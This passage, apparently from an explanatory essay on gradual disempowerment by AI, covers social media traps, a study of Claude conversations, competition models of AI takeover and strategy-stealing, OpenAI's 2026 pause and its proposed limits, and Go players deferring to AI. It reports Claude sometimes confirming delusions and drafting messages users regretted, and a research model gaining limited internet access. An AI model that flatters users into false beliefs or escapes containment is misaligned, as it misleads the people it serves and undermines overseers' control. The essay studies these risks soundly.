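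The trap is an externality, because each new user makes staying away worse for everyone else. It works only because the platform is full of people, so it doesn't require them to matter less to the platform. It can also arise without a recommendation algorithm or even weak self-control. One example from Bursztyn and colleagues is the green bubble that marks a text message from someone without an iPhone. Companies can make such traps worse on purpose. According to the policy brief, TikTok hides comments, and X hides full threads, from people without accounts.

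A market failure is therefore enough to explain the result. The experiment can't rule out that the result is also an early sign of disempowerment, because it didn't vary how the feeds rank posts or how much the platforms need people. A better test would be whether a platform that filled its feed with AI-made videos then offered human creators worse terms. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a possible precursor. As platforms rely more on algorithms and less on subscriptions, creators have less control over who sees their work, and a change in the ranking can ruin a creator, but for now the platforms still need people to make the videos.

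People can also escape this kind of trap together. Australia has banned children under 16 from having social media accounts. Some of the researchers have founded Nomo, a company that helps groups take breaks from social media at the same time. They have a commercial interest in that remedy, and they say it is an open question whether many people will adopt it.

### What chatbot users hand over

*Who's in Charge?* looks for a more personal loss of control. Two of its four authors, Douglas and Duvenaud, also co-wrote the original paper, and the other two worked at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot they studied, Claude. The four used Claude models to screen and rate 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or take over decisions that ought to reflect their values.

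Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, which includes Claude confirming a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. The study also looked for signs of actual harm. Users seemed to have adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and regretted it immediately, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". These figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret something later may never tell the chatbot.

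In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got more approval than average, as did those in which users had apparently come to believe something false. Approval was well below average where users seemed to have acted, or made a moral judgement, against their own values, and many of those users had expressed regret. A company that trained its chatbot on these ratings could end up with the same problem as an engagement-trained feed.

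The researchers then tested a preference model, a program that scores possible answers and helps to train the chatbot. Picking its highest-scoring answers didn't make disempowering replies much more or less common. This suggests that Anthropic's training signal did little to encourage or discourage such replies from Claude.

When Davidson tried to build the strongest case for gradual disempowerment, he imagined companies selling subtly addictive, flattering AI to customers who care less and less about hearing the truth. The approval ratings fit the start of that scenario but don't show that the problem is getting worse. Harmful potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the mix of people leaving ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude.

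Like the social media experiment, the study can't distinguish an early sign of disempowerment from a market failure. Companies are known to give customers what they like now at the expense of what they would want on reflection, and Anthropic still needs its customers. Some of them may also sincerely want to defer, which the study allows for. Deference could still contribute to disempowerment later, but to find out, researchers would have to follow the same people for months and see whether their decisions at work changed too.

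Krueger himself writes in *Ten Different Ways* that he doesn't fully understand or accept the worry that people will lose their abilities by deferring to AI, or see how that loss must end in total disempowerment. A commenter on the essay wanted the possibility taken more seriously, and gave the example of researchers who use AI to automate work on AI safety. They might approve bad research if they let their own judgement weaken.

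## Competition: can anyone afford to keep people in charge?

A researcher who finds that AI is weakening her judgement can go back to doing the work herself, but a company that gives work back to people may lose to a rival that doesn't. Krueger expects this pressure to push aside leaders who try to keep people in charge of decisions. In a comment on the original paper's forum post, he argued that once AI can simulate a human meeting in seconds, it will be "organizational suicide" to spend hours or weeks letting people decide.

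### Two teams, one survivor

Krueger presented the argument to Greenblatt as a simple model. Two teams of people and AI systems compete, and both begin the week with their people in charge. The ruthless team asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The careful team asks for the same thing, on condition that its people are sure to stay in charge. The team with more power at the end of the week survives. Krueger predicted that the ruthless team would survive, but that its people would no longer be in power.

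This conclusion depends largely on the rules. A condition can't make a team more powerful, and because only one team survives, even a tiny loss of power is fatal. Greenblatt asked why both teams couldn't survive, how much power the careful team would lose relative to its rival, and whether it would lose that power once or continually. He also changed the careful team's instruction so that its AI would maximize its people's expected power, which doesn't require certainty.

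His revised model has two AI companies and no government. The ruthless company only wants AI systems descended from its own to hold power, while the careful one wants its people to control as much as possible. The careful company starts anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, with every position in that range equally likely.

If researchers have solved alignment, the careful company's AI can seek power the same way its rival's does, and defer to people only on how to eventually use the resources it gains. It also has to keep those people alive, but that would cost a very rich company almost nothing, so the careful company wins almost half the time.

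If they haven't solved it, the careful company stops for a month to work on safety, and Greenblatt supposed that this might give it a 50% chance of success. To win despite the delay, it needs a starting lead of more than one month. Leads of between one and three months cover two of the six months in the range, and the safety work has to succeed as well:

2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6

Caution has cut the company's chances from one in two to one in six, which is a large drop but still far from certain defeat.

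Greenblatt thought the crux was that Krueger expects safety to require sacrifices indefinitely, whereas Greenblatt expects a one-time sacrifice to help. This difference matters a lot under Greenblatt's own numbers. If every new generation of models needs another month of safety work, which the ruthless company skips, then after two generations the careful company needs a lead of more than two months. It has such a lead in one case out of six. After three generations it can't win at all, even if its safety work never fails.

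Krueger expects a permanent cost because good evidence of safety will remain expensive even if alignment is solved, so people who ship AI without it will win. He also imagined an obedient AI telling its owners that it could build a successor with only a 90% chance of being aligned, but which would win for them if it was. He thinks people would accept. If they accepted seven such offers in a row, and the risks were independent, the chance that every successor was aligned would be 0.9⁷, or about 48%.

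In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson suggests that alignment might become less of a competitive burden. He imagines millions of AI systems working on it at more than a hundred times human speed. If the early ones are aligned well enough to make honest progress, each generation could help align the next. But he also says the problem may get harder as AI becomes more intelligent, in which case the burden might never go away. Neither side has data that would settle this.

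Keeping people in charge also costs less than keeping them employed. A commenter compared two companies that each spend $10,000 a month. One spends half on a human and half on five automated workers, while the other runs ten automated workers, and the commenter argued that an investor would choose the second. Greenblatt accepted that everyone might soon be out of work, but a company with no human staff can still have human owners. One reply put the cost of feeding everybody at about 1% of world output. The commenter answered that maintaining people's current standard of living would take closer to 100% of today's output, though output would grow. The commenter also wondered whether a country that supported its people would lose to one that spent everything on power.

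### Copying a ruthless rival

Greenblatt's optimism about the careful company relies on the strategy-stealing assumption, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano set out in detail. People who copy an unaligned AI's strategy don't need to know yet what they want, because money and computing power are useful for almost any goal. If an unaligned AI held 1% of the world's resources, everyone else could split into 99 groups that each held 1%. Each group would copy the AI's strategy and expect to end up with 1%, so people would keep 99%.

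Christiano doesn't think this is strictly true, only close enough to be a sensible default, and he listed eleven ways it could fail. The one he considered most important is that people can't align their AI. Others would apply even if they could. A rival that doesn't need food or clean air can threaten people with an engineered plague. Some values may be easier to talk people into. Institutions that chase short-term measures of success may also tend to be more effective, which would give those measures an advantage over what people want. This last one is the closest to Kulveit's argument, but Christiano thought institutions were still considerably weaker than people in the relevant sense.

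Another objection is that an AI that respects its user's wishes will also respect the user's mistakes. A commenter told Christiano that one such mistake is failing to understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it.

Another commenter used a small game to show that recklessness can also be an advantage. A careful player values its own win at 3, its rival's win at 2, and ruin for both at 0. The rival values its own win at 3 and everything else at 0. The careful player moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives it a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruining both. If the careful player passes, the rival gets the same options. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

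| The careful player's move | What happens next | Value to the careful player |
|---|---|---|
| Press | 60% chance that it wins, 40% chance of ruin | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 |
| Pass | The rival presses, because 0.6 × 3 beats 0.5 × 3 | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 |
| Surrender | The rival wins | 2 |

The careful player should surrender, even though both players have the same moves, because it minds ruin and its rival doesn't. But this result depends on the careful player valuing a defeat almost as much as a victory. If it valued the rival's win at 1, its best move would be to press the button, and both players would face a 40% chance of ruin.

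The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that even if alignment is solved, good values may lose to "locust-like" ones that pursue growth and power for their own sake. People who wanted to keep up might have to give up some of what they wanted power for.

Christiano also replied that a large majority can stop a dangerous minority instead of having to copy it, but only if the majority acts together.

### What does an agreement cost?

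Duvenaud granted that an AI truly aligned with one person would look for ways out of a race that hurts everybody, but he wanted to know how hard it would be to coordinate. If it is easy, people may be fine, and if it is hard, they may walk into the trap "with eyes wide open". Douglas gave the example of an executive who can't stop a harmful practice alone, because if only her company gives it up, it loses business to competitors and the harm continues. This is a race to the bottom, in which each party drops a safeguard because its rivals have, though all would prefer to keep it.

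Byrnes argued that good advice isn't enough if only some people take it. Suppose half the relevant decision-makers let their AI assistants negotiate a treaty to protect human oversight, and the other half think the idea is stupid. The race goes on, so the half who listened don't get even part of the treaty's benefit. Strategy-stealing protects each group's share of influence, but an agreement may need nearly everyone to join.

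Davidson answers that "nearly everyone" may be a handful of companies and states that deal with one another repeatedly. Repeated dealings can make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose two companies each earn 3 in every round in which both cooperate and 1 in every round in which both cheat. A company that cheats while the other cooperates earns 5 once, but the other never cooperates again. Cheating gains 2 in that round but loses 2 in every later round, so cooperating earns at least as much on average if the chance of another round is at least one half.

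This helps Davidson's case if the companies are arguing over something like how addictive their chatbots can be, since they will have to deal with each other again next year. It helps less if one company could cheat once and get so far ahead that the others never catch up, because they would have no later chance to punish it.

Davidson raised another difficulty with his own argument. One country's AI might have to inspect all of the training data and code behind another's before it could trust that AI to keep a promise. The other country would refuse, fearing that the inspecting AI, which nobody would have verified either, would leak its secrets. Countries might also reject mutually beneficial deals because they thought the other side had behaved unforgivably.

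In the comments, one of the paper's authors wrote that the most worrying outcome was for ideas in favour of handing power to AI to prevail. Davidson agreed that ordinary economic competition could spread such ideas, and that people would be "screwed" if the AI that received the power was sufficiently misaligned. He did "buy it", but would call it "competitive pressure to hand off to misaligned AI" rather than a feedback loop between the economy, the state and culture. He was still puzzled about why people couldn't coordinate to take the power back if the AI wasn't seeking it. Greenblatt similarly accepts that a race could end in misaligned AI taking power, but says that this isn't the threat the paper describes.

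### Is the AI race an early sign?

Krueger calls the AI race a great example of the problem, because companies and nations care more about being the ones to build superintelligence than about building it carefully. He also sees the beginnings of ideologies that favour handing over power quickly. In a comment on Davidson's post, one of the paper's authors wrote that the dynamics of gradual disempowerment were "already at play" in the race, which was "burning the commons every day".

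AI companies still depend on researchers, investors and customers, and their leaders are choosing to compete, so the race doesn't show that institutions are neglecting people because they need them less. The stronger claim is that the race will help cause disempowerment later, by making companies hand decisions to systems they can't yet trust. If that's right, companies will drop safeguards they would rather keep. Events in the autumn of 2026 give this mixed support.

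OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. Its leaders later said the pause came "at a real competitive cost", as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the pause began on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access, and ended on 1 October. A leading company therefore gave up time in the race, as Krueger's careful team does just before it loses. But the loss was small, since in Greenblatt's model an eleven-day delay would lower a company's chance of finishing first from 50% to about 44%. The pause also followed an actual lapse in containment, so it doesn't show whether a company would stop for longer over a danger that was still hypothetical.

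On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that the leading companies agree on limits to how far AI can surpass people. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that companies would have to prove their safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improved. Under this proposal, safety remains a burden on companies at every stage, at least for now, which is closer to Krueger's assumption than to Greenblatt's. Altman and Brockman also doubted that alignment would be enough, writing that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

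OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested perplexity as a yardstick in an essay on 22 November. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text before the later stages of training, and lower is better. OpenAI tests it on private code kept out of the training data. The logarithm of its models' perplexity was about 0.99 at the time of GPT-3.5, and models began solving open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. Under Pachocki's plan, companies wouldn't cross the first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone.

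Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December by publishing the company's own curve. He pointed out that each company tests on its own code, so the numbers aren't comparable. He also warned that a limit on this measure would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards high-scoring outputs, and that this might be more dangerous. GPT-4o and o1 both score close to 0.904 on the proposed measure, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The Rupture Brief notes that Kaplan's post discusses outside evaluators working inside the companies, while neither OpenAI essay includes outside checks.

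This exchange gives Davidson's view some support. There were few players, they could see the danger, and a rival responded with data within two weeks. But they also ran into a problem he had raised with his own argument, which is that a company can't rely on a limit that its competitors measure in private and can get around with a different kind of training. By early December they were still discussing a limit and had not begun to follow one.

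Antitrust law may also make it harder for companies to agree to slow down. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. The Associated Press reported the case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one. The claim is only an allegation, but the risk of being sued could discourage the kind of agreement Davidson has in mind. Here people, rather than AI, are making the companies compete, through a law meant to protect customers, and a legislature could grant an exemption.

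### A game with nothing at stake

People may hand decisions to AI even when they gain very little. Vazquez Nunez (2026), in *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI*, describes teaching at an online school for the board game Go from 2020. The school ran a practice league with no prizes or ratings. Vazquez Nunez estimates that about half the students used AI in at least one game and one in ten did so chronically. In some games, both sides played the AI's best moves from start to finish.

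The teachers learned why from confessions and later interviews. Most students had meant to play normally, got stuck on a difficult move, and looked at the AI program already running on their second screen. Others wanted to avoid looking incompetent. They generally felt they were still in control and that the AI was helping them express their own ideas. Vazquez Nunez thinks they were mistaken, and compares them to mathematics students who can follow every step of a proof but are lost in the exam.

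The post is explicitly anecdotal, and the estimates come from one teacher. The commenter hold my fish argued that cheating in a friendly game is wrong mostly because it is rude to an opponent who wanted to play a human, so disempowerment wasn't the main issue. Another commenter thought people had always outsourced their judgement to professionals and reference guides. Vazquez Nunez replied that people used to delegate mostly to other humans, whereas AI now does much of the work through which people share culture and resources, and is unlikely to share their interests.

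It is also unclear whether Go players are getting worse. Researchers whose work was covered by Scientific American used an AI program to rate 5.8 million moves from games played since 1950, and concluded that human play had improved after AI arrived. But *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, a critique of this work, points out that a related group had found improvement only up to move 60, and that the opening is almost never decisive. Vazquez Nunez takes this to mean that players memorise the AI's openings without understanding them. A commenter suggested instead that openings may be where AI has produced the ideas humans can most easily use.

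It took little to stop the cheating, and this is the most useful detail for the argument about competition. Organisers of important online tournaments made players use cameras that a determined cheat could easily have got around, and AI use almost disappeared. Those tournaments had different players and higher stakes than the school, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Tunçarslan (2026), who works on AI governance, observed that Go players had never stopped thinking that cheating was dishonourable. Cheating spread because accusing someone was socially difficult, appeals tended to succeed, and organisers found it easier to look away. Vazquez Nunez makes a similar comparison with online chess, where websites detect cheats automatically and are willing to punish them, and AI use is less of a problem.
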